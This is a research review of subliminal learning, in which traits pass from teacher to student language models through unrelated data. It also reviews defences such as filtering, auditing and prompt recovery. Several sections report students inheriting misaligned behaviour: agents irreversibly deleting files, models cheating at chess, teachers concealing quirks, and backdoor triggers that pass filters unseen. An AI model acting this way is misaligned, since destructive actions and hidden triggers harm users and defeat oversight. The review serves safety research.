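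The usual questions can also miss a trait because many students answer "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but still mention the teacher's animal in stories or everyday advice. The early reports that full fine-tuning transfers nothing relied on sampled answers to questions about favourites, so they may have missed weak effects.

### Does it take Adam?

Most developers train models with Adam rather than plain gradient descent. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, while Adam also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. If one weight's gradient swings between +100 and −100 while another's stays at 0.01, plain gradient descent moves the first weight back and forth in large steps and barely moves the second. Adam gives both steps a similar size, so the second weight moves steadily.

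Blank and colleagues found that Qwen picked up a love of cats when trained with Adam but not with plain gradient descent, even when they tuned the learning rates so that the final training loss was similar. They traced the failure to a small share of the LoRA weights with exceptionally large gradients, which overwhelmed a weak but consistent push along the teacher's vector. When they froze the tenth of the weights with the largest gradients and gave all the others the same scale, Qwen acquired the trait. This suggests that the student needs some way to keep a few weights from dominating, though not necessarily Adam.

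Nief and colleagues reported that plain gradient descent passed on the trait about as well as Adam. Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce this with the same settings. Feng and colleagues then found that the result depends on the data. With a learning rate of 3 (15,000 times the one they used for Adam), plain gradient descent passed on the trait from 100,000 different lists. It failed on 10,000 lists repeated to give the same number of steps, while Adam succeeded in both cases. So Adam makes transfer easier but isn't necessary. It still isn't clear how Nief and colleagues got plain gradient descent to work with only 10,000 lists.

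The dispute clears up a mismatch with the proof by Cloud and colleagues, which assumes plain gradient descent. Given enough data, large language models trained this way can pick up the teacher's traits after all. The practical importance is small, because very few developers train language models with this method.

### A preference that depends on the prompt

Nief and colleagues' other finding has held up better. Qwen's software adds the default system prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud, unless the user supplies another. In most experiments this prompt is therefore present both when the student trains on numbers and when researchers ask it about animals. Nief and colleagues varied the two separately. At rank 32, students of a wolf-loving teacher named wolves in these percentages of their answers:

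| Prompt during training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt | Tested with empty prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 19.9 | 12.9 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 95.7 | 13.0 |
| Empty | 2.3 | 18.8 | 16.0 |

The ChatGPT prompt is the same text with "ChatGPT, created by OpenAI" in place of Qwen and its maker. A student trained with the ChatGPT prompt expressed a love of wolves under that prompt but almost never mentioned them when the prompt called it Qwen.

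The 12.9% in the first row is probably not a remnant of the trait, even though the model named wolves only 8.9% of the time before training. With an empty prompt at test time, the figure stays between 10.7% and 13.1% at every rank from 2 to 256, while with the Qwen prompt it ranges from 1.0% to 50.4%. Students trained with the ChatGPT prompt give nearly the same result. This model seems to name wolves about 12% of the time with an empty prompt after almost any training on numbers, in which case the trait has vanished altogether.

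Using the same prompt for training and answering doesn't guarantee transfer. A student of a cat-loving teacher named cats 39.0% of the time at rank 8 when the Qwen prompt was used for both, and 0.6% of the time when the ChatGPT prompt was. Nobody has explained why a preference for wolves transfers with the ChatGPT prompt but a preference for cats doesn't.

To find where the preference arises, Nief and colleagues switched the LoRA correction on and off for individual tokens. Most of the effect remained when the correction was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and hardly any remained when it was active everywhere else. When students trained with an empty system prompt, the effect arose instead at the formatting markers that every conversation contains, and it disappeared when the researchers removed those as well. Whether the familiar sentence was present mattered more than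 where it appeared. For owls, moving it from the system prompt to the start of the user's message at test time raised the effect from 16.1% to 51.8% at rank 32.

This can be reconciled with a vector that the student always adds. Blank and colleagues measured the student's vector with a neutral system prompt in place. The student may have learned to produce the vector when it reads the text that came before every list in training, and the vector may then carry over to later tokens. Nief and colleagues' own results point towards this explanation. At ranks below 64, the strongest single direction in each weight correction recovered most of the preference. When they copied the relevant activations, at many different tokens, from a student with the Qwen prompt into an untrained model with the ChatGPT prompt, the preference appeared there too.

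Feng and colleagues tested all their students with the default prompt, so their reply does not address the dependence on context. Larger datasets might make the preference more general, as they did with rank, but nobody in this dispute has run that experiment. For now, a test under one system prompt is weak evidence of how the model will behave under another. A company could test a student with its own prompt, find no preference, and release a model that shows one when a customer uses the default.

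### Do prompted teachers pass on a vector?

In August 2026, Hadley and Gultepe challenged the account of Blank and colleagues more directly. They compared students of teachers made with a system prompt to students of teachers made with a steering vector. In a student of a steered teacher, the change in activations closely matched the teacher's vector, with a sharp peak at the layer where they had added it. The words most strongly associated with the change were "Cats", "CAT" and "cats". In some cases, students of prompted teachers liked the animals at least as much, but their activation changes showed no such peak. For one dog-loving Gemma student, the associated words included "loneliness", "infants" and "continually".

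This comparison is less damaging than it looks, because Hadley and Gultepe compared both kinds of student with the same vector. They built this vector by asking the model to "Tell me about" each of 55 animals and taking the difference between one animal and the average. Blank and colleagues built theirs from the system prompt itself. Telling a model to love cats and think about them all the time may well shift it in a different direction than asking it for information about cats. A student could therefore copy the system prompt's effect faithfully and still look nothing like Hadley and Gultepe's vector.

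In their other test, which is more convincing, Hadley and Gultepe froze all the weights and trained only a steering vector, which could take any direction, on the lists. The vector passed on the trait even better than LoRA did when the lists came from steered teachers, but it failed when they came from prompted teachers. They conclude that a prompt changes the activations at every layer in many ways, and that one vector can't always reproduce all those changes.

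The failure doesn't prove that no suitable vector exists, because their vector could act at only one layer, and a vector trained to predict digits might learn to predict them in some other way. But Llama students of their prompted teachers named the animal almost every time, so there was a strong effect to reproduce. The models may also behave differently. Hadley and Gultepe used Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, while Blank and colleagues mostly used Qwen and intervened on Llama only for a student trained on paraphrases. Feng and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that the two kinds of teacher leave different traces. Lists from a steered teacher passed on the trait about equally well at every LoRA rank, and 10,000 of them were enough to pass it on even under full fine-tuning.

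*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence for the other side. Its teachers had system prompts, and its model was Qwen3-VL, which handles pictures as well as text. After training on numbers alone, students processed unrelated pictures as though they were slightly closer to pictures of the teacher's animal. The researchers averaged each student's change over the text tokens and added this constant vector to the untrained model. This shifted how the model processed pictures in the same direction as the student's training had, but about twice as far. When an image generator used the altered model to read its prompts, it drew cats 7.2 percentage points more often, compared with 5.3 for the cat students. The vector clearly contains a large part of what the student learned, though it isn't an exact copy, since it overshoots by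 a factor of two.

A single vector probably carries much of a simple preference in Qwen models, but nobody yet knows how much it carries elsewhere. Applying Blank and colleagues' interventions to Hadley and Gultepe's students would do much to settle the question.

The vector may also be only partly a preference. Amjith and colleagues trained some students on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named cats 39% of the time, about as often as students of a cat-loving teacher (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). Only one student in three also named cats often when asked which animal it hated. The teacher's attitude did matter for the colour crimson. Students named it as their favourite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. So a student of the cat-loving teacher may learn partly to love cats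 and partly just to mention them more.

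## April to November 2026: Unsafe habits, skills and hidden triggers

Between April and November 2026, several groups tested whether unsafe habits, skills and hidden triggers can pass to a student model through data that contain no example of them. All three can, at least in part, but often only under conditions that few developers would create. Unlike a stated love of cats, such traits might do a good deal of harm, for example if an agent deletes files it could have archived, or if a model behaves well until it meets a certain word.

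### A teacher that preferred to delete

Agents are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Developers often train a small agent on records of a larger one's work. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) tested whether removing any dangerous records makes this training safe.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 150 tasks where deletion was the right answer, such as dealing with an account that posts automated spam. This teacher model then wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and writing reports. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word like "delete", "purge" or "clean". A typical remaining plan was to record the results of a load test with the report tool. The researchers then trained a fresh copy of Llama on the remaining plans.

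The researchers tested this student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as handling a suspicious file, where it could delete something or instead archive it, back it up or flag it for review. Over 1,500 trials, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the untrained model. The models only wrote plans in this test and did not carry them out. In a multi-turn version, software carried out each tool call and showed the model the result, for up to eight turns. The student irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of these episodes, compared with 6.4% for the untrained model.

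### What the controls explain

The student's behaviour could have changed because its teacher was prone to deletion, or just because it had trained on several dozen or more very short plans. To separate the two effects, Dang and colleagues made two control teachers. One learned random harmless tasks. The other, the format-matched control, learned the same 150 tasks as the deletion-prone teacher, in the same format, but with a reversible tool in place of each destructive one. Each control teacher then wrote plans for its own student.

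| Model | Single turn: destructive action first | Multi-turn: destructive action first | Multi-turn: episodes ending in destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of format-matched teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of deletion-prone teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

In the single-turn test, both control students became more destructive, although neither of their teachers had learned to delete. The likely reason is the format of the teachers' plans. The untrained model wrote plans of about 65 words with three or four tool calls, whereas the fine-tuned teachers wrote about ten words with one call. A student trained on these shorter plans learns to act at once, and sometimes that action is destructive. In the multi-turn test, where the models could investigate first, the control students' first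 actions were nearly as safe as the untrained model's. The deletion-prone teacher's student remained 20 points above the format-matched control, and this gap is the better measure of what it inherited.

The format-matched control isn't perfectly neutral, because its teacher had learned to prefer reversible actions. The student may have picked up some of that caution, which would explain why it did better than the random-task student in the single-turn test. The effect in that test is 28.6 points when measured against the format-matched control (35.5% versus 6.9%), but 19.1 points against the random-task control (16.4%). The choice of control matters much less for the first action in the multi-turn test, where the two controls differ by 0.2 points.

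The 35.5% is also less precise than the number of trials suggests. All 1,500 trials came from three students that differed only in the random seeds used for training, and they chose destruction first in 59.8%, 37.8% and 8.8% of trials. The standard error of their average is about 15 points, and testing the same three students again would reveal little about how a fourth would behave. The filter had also missed one plan with a destructive tool call. When the researchers removed that plan and retrained the student with the lowest rate, its rate rose from 8.8% to 27.8%, which is hard to explain except as instability in the training. The better evidence that the effect is real is that 12 of the 15 students trained across five pairings of Llama and Qwen models ended up above their untrained baseline.

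It isn't clear what in the plans passed on the habit. The visible choices can't easily explain it, because the surviving plans used milder actions than the format-matched teacher's, so a student that copied them should have become more cautious.

The filter itself may have helped pass on the habit. It kept 64, 245 and 127 of the 400 plans for the three seeds, but nearly all of the control teachers' plans. If a teacher deleted things whenever a task involved old data but handled other tasks safely, the filter would remove every plan about old data. Each remaining plan would be harmless, but the mix of tasks would still depend on the teacher's habit, which an inspector reading one plan at a time wouldn't see. Going by the order in which Dang and colleagues list the seeds, the student with the fewest surviving plans was the most destructive, and the student with the most surviving plans was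 the least destructive. But a teacher with a stronger habit would both lose more plans and teach the habit better, so this doesn't prove that the selection matters. Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion weights also passed on the habit when the filter kept most of their plans.

When the prompt forbade destruction, students in nearly every condition obeyed at least 97% of the time. Training had a larger effect when models had five harmless alternatives to deletion than when they had one. With one alternative, the untrained model was destructive 77.2% of the time and the student 82.7%. With five, the rates were 9.2% and 49.9%.

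### Other unsafe tendencies

Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on an unsafe tendency through numbers alone. They added a steering vector to a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, which made it cheat in nearly every game of a chess benchmark designed to test for cheating. They then trained three students on 100,000 of this teacher's number lists, using the probabilities it gave to possible outputs as well as the outputs it chose. The students cheated or tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model before this training. Students of control teachers, some of which had random steering vectors, did so in at most 7.3% of games, so training on number lists doesn't cause cheating in general. Because the original model occasionally cheated too, the students may have acquired a stronger version of a tendency they already had.

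König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher model's behaviour passes to its student. They steered two teachers to handle harmful requests less safely and trained students only on benign data. The Qwen2.5 students picked up as much as 61% of the change. The Llama 2 students picked up 25% to 32%, and only when the steering exceeded a certain strength.

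A student can become misaligned without training on text the teacher wrote. Askin and colleagues had students write their own answers while a misaligned teacher scored each token, and the students became more misaligned than when they trained on the teacher's text. The researchers also compared the effects of subjects, such as medicine and finance, with those of tasks, such as giving advice and summarising. Misalignment passed most strongly to prompts with the same task as the teacher's misaligned training, even when the subject was different. With the same teacher, changing the data affected how misaligned the student became, but not which tasks were most affected. A test on the subject of the training data could therefore miss where the student behaves worst.

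These teachers and students shared a base model. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) passed a tendency to students of other models through correct answers to science and technology questions. They used 22 short scenarios to train one version of Qwen3-32B to accept harm to people for the sake of an objective and another to avoid it. Each version then answered the same questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers. After training on them, students took a test in which an agent must choose between its objective and avoiding a stated risk to people. These are the shares of scenarios in which they avoided the harm:

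| Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Unchanged teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 45.6% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B (IBM) | 28.1% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

The column for the unchanged teacher shows the effect of ordinary distillation. The two altered teachers moved their students away from that baseline in opposite directions. When Tang and Yen left divergence tokens (about 2% of positions) out of the training loss, the gap between these two groups of students shrank by 29% for Qwen and 59% for Granite. Leaving out the same number of random tokens didn't shrink it.

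This is closer to ordinary distillation than to the owl experiment, because the answers were prose, and different models share many associations for prose. The effect was weaker with teachers made from a Mistral model, and students showed no consistent change in how often they complied with openly harmful requests.

### A skill no model could have met before

A model could cheat or act recklessly without learning anything new. To test for a new skill, Dubiński and colleagues needed a task that wasn't in any pretraining data. They made a tiny neural network with 420 random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others, and fine-tuned a Qwen teacher on 50,000 examples until it could predict the network's outputs well.

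The teacher then wrote 250,000 continuations of short word lists and answered 10,000 everyday instructions. The researchers removed any output that contained digits or words from the task. They trained a student on the rest by logit distillation, using the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens. They also removed digits and number words from those tokens.

They scored the predictions with R², the share of the variation in the true outputs that a model's predictions explain:

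R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average output)

For example, if the true outputs are −6, 0 and 6 and the model predicts −2, 0 and 2, the squared errors add up to 32. The squared distances of the true outputs from their average add up to 72, so R² is 1 − 32/72, or about 0.56. Always guessing the average gives an R² of 0.

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.92 |
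| Student trained on the teacher's probabilities | 0.38 |
| Linear fit to the task's examples | 0.27 |
| Student trained on sampled text | 0.00 |

The linear fit is a demanding comparison because it used 50,000 correct examples, while the student saw none. The student still beat it, which shows that it learned some of the network's nonlinear behaviour as well as its overall linear trend. But this was the best result from three random networks. On the other two, students scored 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear fits' 0.27 and 0.26. The skill evidently passed to the student in all three cases, but there is weaker evidence that students learned more than a linear fit could.

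The student trained on sampled text learned the form of the answer but nothing useful about the function. It always replied with four whole numbers, which the untrained model had done in only 3 of 3,000 attempts.

It was easier to strengthen a skill that the student already had. The same Qwen model could count how often a letter occurs in a list of words, but got only 27.3% of the questions right. A teacher trained on the task scored 95.2%, and a student trained on 11,000 of its sampled text answers to unrelated instructions reached 59.8%. The instructions weren't responsible for the improvement, because a student trained on answers to the same instructions from the original model, which hadn't been trained on the task, scored only 26.6%.

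The 59.8% result depended on an unusual setting. The researchers restricted LoRA in both teacher and student to the attention weights, which bring in information from earlier tokens. With LoRA on all the main layers, a more common choice, the student reached 44.1%.

*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) reports that knowledge of a benchmark can also pass from teacher to student through lists of numbers. The researchers trained a Qwen teacher on the training questions of ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and had it write 3,000 number lists. Training on these lists raised a smaller Qwen student's score on the test questions from 50.0% to 56.3%. A student trained on lists from a teacher without the science training scored 47.4%.

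The same comparison on GPQA gave 29.8% and 28.3%, a difference of three questions out of 198. Guessing would score about 25%. Training on numbers barely improved Gemma students' scores on ARC-Challenge. Most results come from a single training run, and the Qwen student may have become better at multiple-choice questions without learning any science. Its ARC result is surprising and needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The teacher and student were different sizes of Qwen, and a love of cats had not passed between sizes in earlier experiments.

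### Triggers that the training data never contained

A backdoor is a behaviour that a model shows only when a certain trigger is present. It ought to be hard to pass on through unrelated data. Without the trigger, a model with a backdoor should write much the same text as a model without one, so the student has little to learn from.

Dang and colleagues tested a teacher that destroyed things mainly when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Its students inherited none of this behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues successfully passed on a trigger using a teacher that answered in French if the prompt gave a female name and in English otherwise. Students trained on its number lists replied in French to 23.5% of prompts with female names and to none with male names or no name. They also replied in French to 20.2% of prompts with female names that the teacher had not trained on, so they had learned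 something more general than a list of names.

Mansurov and colleagues help explain the difference. They used teachers that refused to answer when the prompt contained a trigger, and trained students both on sampled text and on the teachers' probabilities. The table gives their results for a trigger made of common words, with students trained on answers to ordinary questions.

| Study | Trigger and behaviour | Trained on sampled text | Trained on the teacher's probabilities |
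|---|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues | Phrase → destructive action | No transfer from filtered plans | Not tested |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Common words → refusal | 0–3% from 3,000 answers | 19–85.5% from answers to the same 3,000 prompts |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Female name → French | 8.5% from 4.5 million number lists | 23.5% from 90,000 number lists |

A shortage of data seems to explain the failure in the deletion study better than a weak teacher does. The teacher may have been too weak, since it was destructive in only 18% to 64% of tasks with the trigger, depending on the seed. But the refusal teachers responded to their triggers almost perfectly, and sampled text still passed on nothing. Suppose that learning the trigger raises the probability of a refusal on ordinary prompts from 0.0001 to 0.0003. Either way, 3,000 sampled answers would contain less than one refusal on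 average, while the teacher's probabilities would show the increase in every answer.

The French experiment fits this. The student trained on sampled text gave no French answers to female names until about 3.4 million examples into training. Its rate of French answers to those names later reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the last checkpoint.

The transfer of the French trigger also depended on other choices in the setup. For the 90,000 lists, Dubiński and colleagues kept the half that was most characteristic of the teacher compared with the untrained model, which makes the signal stronger than in the data a developer would normally collect. They also applied LoRA only to the attention weights. When they applied rank-8 LoRA to all the main layers, the rate never rose above 1%. Even under the favourable settings, the rate varied from 15.0% to 38.8% across the three students.

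The students given the refusal trigger were trained in a less unusual way, with full fine-tuning. However, the researchers had made the trigger from common words in the training questions, so the student had seen its parts, though not the refusals that went with them. Other triggers passed less well through the same questions.

### More than one vector can carry

These results are some evidence against the idea that a student mostly learns to add a single steering vector to its activations. That idea came from work on traits created with system prompts, and no system prompt that Dubiński and colleagues tried came close to producing the new skills. The best prompt for letter counting raised accuracy from 27.3% to 29.8%.

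The researchers then trained a steering vector directly on each task, using correct answers, and compared it with the student that had never been trained on the task.

| Test | Student | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, whole numbers (R²) | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Random network, numbers ending in .5 (R²) | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Random network, numbers written as words (R²) | 0.16 | −0.13 |
| Letter counts from 0 to 10 | 59.8% | 48.8% |
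| Letter counts from 11 to 15 | 11.1% | 0.0% |

The vector did very well on questions like those it was trained on, but badly on others. The student had learned a somewhat more general skill. This comparison doesn't rule out vectors altogether, because the researchers added theirs at only one layer and only at the last token of the prompt. They also trained it on the task instead of extracting it from the student. Vectors added at several layers might do better.

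The success with the French trigger is also compatible with the idea. In the version with sampled text, the teacher's habit came from a single steering vector, which the researchers added whether or not the prompt contained a name. The model's existing knowledge of names could have supplied the condition, leaving the vector only to connect it to French. The chess teacher also had a single vector, so the evidence that one vector isn't enough comes from the two skills. The idea may still hold for many preferences and tendencies.

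### Neighbouring traits

Most of these tests look only for the teacher's own trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* describes an October 2026 study that looked at its neighbours as well. The researchers gave teachers a favourite from lists of 30 colours, animals or cities, and trained a student for each. They then measured how the probability of all 30 answers had changed. For a teacher's trait z and an answer z′, the score is the average over ten questions of

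log [probability of z′ after training / probability of z′ before training]

This gives a 30-by-30 table for each experiment. A conventional test would use only the 30 diagonal cells, where teacher and answer match.

Across 30 such experiments with five models, at least one other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite in 678 of 900 cases (75.3%). In 508 of those cases, at least one of the answers that gained more came from the same group as the favourite, such as a similar colour. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that loved emerald could favour green more than emerald. When the teacher loved vermilion, the student's scores were higher than a control student's by 10.89 for red, 6.21 for scarlet and only 0.16 for vermilion. The scores are natural logarithms, so a difference of 0.16 means an increase of about 17%, and 6.21 means a nearly 500-fold increase.

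Part of this may be simply because "red" is easier to elicit than "vermilion", whichever model is the teacher. To correct for that, the researchers subtracted each row's and column's average before comparing groups. Related answers still gained more than unrelated ones in all 30 experiments.

The study also supports part of the steering-vector account. In twelve experiments with one Qwen model, the researchers added the vector of each teacher's prompt to the untrained model and recorded which answers became more likely. These shifts correlated with the students' changes at 0.35 to 0.81. The numbers most closely entangled with each trait were much weaker predictors of the students' changes.

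If unsafe habits behave like colours, a developer who tests a student only for its teacher's known fault could miss a related fault. Nobody has made a table like this for unsafe habits, and it is harder to say which habits are related than which colours are.

### From number lists to pictures

A trait can also appear in a kind of output that the student was not trained on. In the study that found cat students drawn towards pictures of cats, Amjith and colleagues trained 56 Qwen3-VL students on number lists. The students covered 32 traits, including animals, colours, patterns and art styles. The researchers did not train the part of the model that first processes an image, so any change had to come from the language model behind it.

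To measure the change, the researchers compared how the student and the original model represented 160 unrelated pictures, such as clouds and landscapes. For a cat student, a shift of 100% would mean that its representations of these pictures had moved towards cats by the full distance between real pictures of cats and pictures of other animals. Of the 56 students, 53 shifted towards their trait. The average shift was 5.4% for the main animals and colours, 9.0% for art styles and 23.8% for patterns. Students of a teacher without a trait didn't shift towards the main animals and colours (−0.1%).

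The researchers also used students, including a few for other animals, to process prompts for Qwen-Image, an image generator they left unchanged. With an owl student, the prompt "A creature of the night." produced an owl 7.9 percentage points more often than with the original model. A leopard student raised the share of leopards for "A spotted animal." by 9.4 points. Colours, patterns and art styles appeared hardly more often, although the students' internal representations had shifted at least as far as they had for animals.

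The difference seems to lie in how the generator uses the prompt. A small change spread over all the words can turn an unspecified creature into a cat, but the colour of a dress depends mainly on the generator's input at the word "dress". So a student may have a trait that doesn't show in some kinds of output. A trait could also affect the pictures that another system makes with a model without showing in the model's text, so a company that tests only the text could miss it.

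### How far this is from deception

Dubiński and colleagues chose skills, triggers and chess because more worrying traits are hard to create and measure reliably. They had in mind models with a secret loyalty, which seem neutral but quietly promote a person or a government, and models that behave well except where they can fool whatever is scoring them. Such a model would need to recognise opportunities, act on them and avoid giving itself away in many different situations. Experiments have separately passed on a simple trigger, a tendency to cheat and part of a new skill, but nobody has yet passed on a combination that amounts to a hidden aim.

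As in the earlier experiments, the training data were also much purer than a company's. A real dataset would mix many sources, which should weaken the signal, but it would also be larger and might contain text related to the trait, which could strengthen it. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test which effect is larger. The deletion experiment is the closest to practice, since developers do train agents on filtered records of other agents, but even there the researchers gave the teacher its habit on purpose.

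A deceptive trait may work poorly when a student model learns only part of it. A student that gains half of its teacher's skill at counting letters is still better at counting letters, but one that learns a secret aim and only half of the teacher's discretion is likely to reveal the aim. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) provides some evidence for this. Its 14 teachers had been given quirks that they usually denied having. Under three system prompts, the teachers confessed in 4%, 7% and 22% of cases on average, while their students' rates peaked at 16%, 40% and 65%. Using each student's peak rate exaggerates the difference. Even so, many of these students seem to have learned what their teachers were hiding without learning to hide it equally well.

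## 2026: Finding and limiting inherited traits in synthetic data

A developer who trains on model-written text can try to keep an unwanted trait out of the student when choosing the teacher, cleaning its text, training the student and testing the result. In 2026, researchers proposed tools for most of these steps. The tools do well on animal preferences, which most of the experiments used. There is much less evidence about how well they work on the traits that a company would worry about.

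### Recording who wrote the data

The easiest precaution is to record where each example came from. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports that the traits a student model picked up depended on the prompts used to generate the data as well as on the model that wrote it. A useful record would therefore name the teacher, its base model, its system prompt and the requests it answered. The base model matters most for faint signals, which pass far more easily between copies of one model than between unrelated models.

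A record of which model wrote which data doesn't remove inherited traits, but other precautions depend on it. If somebody discovers a fault in a teacher a year later, the developer can find the text that teacher wrote. STIFLE, one of the remedies below, needs several datasets known to come from the same teacher. Developers can easily keep records for data they generate, but doing so for text from the web is nearly impossible. The web pages DeepSeek collected, for instance, contained many answers by OpenAI's models, which DeepSeek says it never meant to collect.

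### Testing the teacher

It makes sense to test the teacher with the same system prompt it will have when it writes the data, since a few sentences in that prompt created most of the traits in these experiments. But a test catches only the faults that someone thinks to look for, and a teacher may conceal a fault. In the experiment with 14 secretive teachers, the students revealed their teachers' quirks more readily than the teachers did. A second test could therefore be to train a small trial student on some of the teacher's text and question the student too.

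Privacy researchers already do something similar. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes how to test whether synthetic text reveals records that its teacher trained on. The researchers train a second model on the synthetic text and check whether it assigns a higher probability to a planted record than to a similar record that the teacher was not trained on. Each document may contain only a trace of the planted record, but training combines these traces in the second model's weights.

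### What filtering can remove

Filtering works on traits that show in particular words, which is why OpenAI could delete examples that mentioned its models' favourite creatures. It is much less effective against other traits. The deletion-prone agent's student, for example, learned from plans that contained no destructive tool calls except one that the filter missed. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) found that the data-level defences it tested did not stop transfer across model families.

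Forbidding the feature that most clearly reveals a teacher model's trait can cause the trait to show in another feature. Kim and Choi tested this in November 2026 with teachers that wrote lists in six formats, such as numbers and punctuation. They found the feature that most distinguished a teacher's lists from a neutral teacher's, prevented the teacher from writing it, and looked at what the teacher wrote instead. A new telltale feature appeared in 102 of 192 combinations of model, trait and format, but in none of 24 runs with neutral prompts.

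The bans did help, though. The widest one cut what a student learned to a quarter, even though 81% of the difference in character frequencies between the two teachers compared remained. Altering a small group of the teacher's internal components while it wrote ordinary numbers also halved the transfer. Altering the same number of randomly chosen components made no detectable difference. Both methods require knowing the trait, and a ban wide enough to work on number lists would probably ruin prose or code.

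### Why single examples look clean

Suppose a neutral teacher model writes 8 as the second digit of 10% of its numbers, and a teacher with a hidden trait does so in 11%. A list of ten numbers would contain an average of 1.0 such numbers from the neutral teacher and 1.1 from the other, so no judge could tell from one list which teacher wrote it. A judge that reads the lists one at a time, without keeping track of earlier ones, would therefore pass them all. Across 10,000 lists, however, the expected totals are 10,000 and 11,000, and chance alone would rarely move the first total by more than 300.

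Training adds up small influences in much the same way. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* scores each example by how much more probable the trait prompt makes it. That score correlated at only 0.05 to 0.27 with the effect of a single training step. The researchers then sorted the examples into ten groups by score and trained a student on each for 200 steps. The groups' average scores correlated at 0.77 to 0.85 with how far the students had moved towards the trait. Part of this rise comes from averaging, since averages nearly always correlate better than single cases, but an auditor who examines whole groups gets the same benefit.

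*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar gap on a different question, whether a developer had fine-tuned a model on certain synthetic documents. The test flagged nearly every collection in which half of the documents had been used for training, but it identified only some of those documents.

One weakness of testing the whole dataset is that harmless differences also add up. Kim and Choi found 8 to 40 differing features even between lists from two neutral system prompts, so somebody still has to work out whether a difference matters. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* describes one way to do this, by predicting from a preference dataset which behaviours training will strengthen or weaken. The predictions matched what the model later learned with an R² of 0.9, and the company can trace each behaviour back to the responsible examples.

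### When clean data makes bad data worse

Even a test of a whole dataset can mislead a developer who later mixes that dataset with others. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues trained students on small sets of bad data that had little or no effect on their own. When the researchers added clean data of the same kind, the students acquired the bad data's trait. In one experiment, the rate of answering in German rose from 0% to 72%. The students showed the trait only on prompts that shared a certain feature with the bad examples.

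The researchers think that because every example in the bad set has both the ordinary task and the distinguishing feature, nothing shows which of the two goes with the trait. The student links the trait mainly to the task, which doesn't come up in normal conversation. The clean examples have the same task without the trait, so the distinguishing feature explains the trait better. A simple statistical model based on this idea reproduces the general shape of the results. When the researchers removed the feature from the data in the German experiment, the effect disappeared in all nine settings they tried.

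Clean data doesn't usually strengthen a trait. Clarke and colleagues cite Schrodi and colleagues' finding that taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased teacher nearly eliminated subliminal learning. The new effect came from data designed to produce it, mostly in two small language models. But developers combine text from several specialised teachers, and the subject of one teacher's text, or a tag naming its source, could act as the distinguishing feature. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing or standardising such tags before mixing the data, though they haven't tested this. Provenance records therefore belong in a separate file, and the dataset to audit is the final mixture.

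### Recovering the hidden prompt

SALVE, a method by Hu and colleagues, tries to put a dataset's hidden trait into words. Suppose a teacher had a system prompt about cats when it wrote its number lists. The average penalty that the same model gives those lists under some other system prompt s is

(randomness of the teacher's own choices) + KL(teacher's probabilities ‖ probabilities under s)

The first part doesn't depend on s, and the second is zero only when s has the same effect as the teacher's prompt. So, given enough unfiltered data, the prompt about cats predicts the lists best. A developer could look for that prompt without training a student.

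Nobody can try every possible prompt, so SALVE first replaces the system prompt with 128 adjustable vectors and tunes them until the model predicts the data well. The vectors needn't correspond to any words. SALVE then asks the model to repeat its system prompt. Because the model often answers with a stock phrase, SALVE builds the answer one sentence at a time. In each round, the model generates 16 continuations of each of four drafts, and SALVE scores all 64 on a sample of the data and keeps the best four.

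Hu and colleagues ran SALVE five times on lists from each of four animal-loving Qwen teachers. Of the 20 recovered prompts, 18 named the right animal, and one described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". The model named the animal 88% of the time with a recovered prompt, 98% with the teacher's real prompt and 5% with the default prompt. Seven methods that search for the words more directly never found the animal. An older method that also tunes vectors and asks the model to describe them found it in 17 of 20 runs, so most of SALVE's success comes from the vectors rather than from building the answer sentence by sentence.

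SALVE recovered the trait from some lists that had failed to pass it on to a student. When Hu and colleagues changed how they trained the students, Llama models that had seemed almost immune acquired the preference from such lists. Developers who rely on trial students should therefore train them in more than one way.

The method also worked on preference data selected to encourage flattery or misalignment. Another model read each recovered prompt and predicted how a student's behaviour would change. For almost all of the five models tested, at least one of three recovered prompts revealed the trait, while prompts recovered from randomly chosen data almost never did. One prompt from the flattery data contained a promise to compliment the user followed by "I'm very judgmental about carbs," so the exact wording of recovered prompts should be read with some caution.

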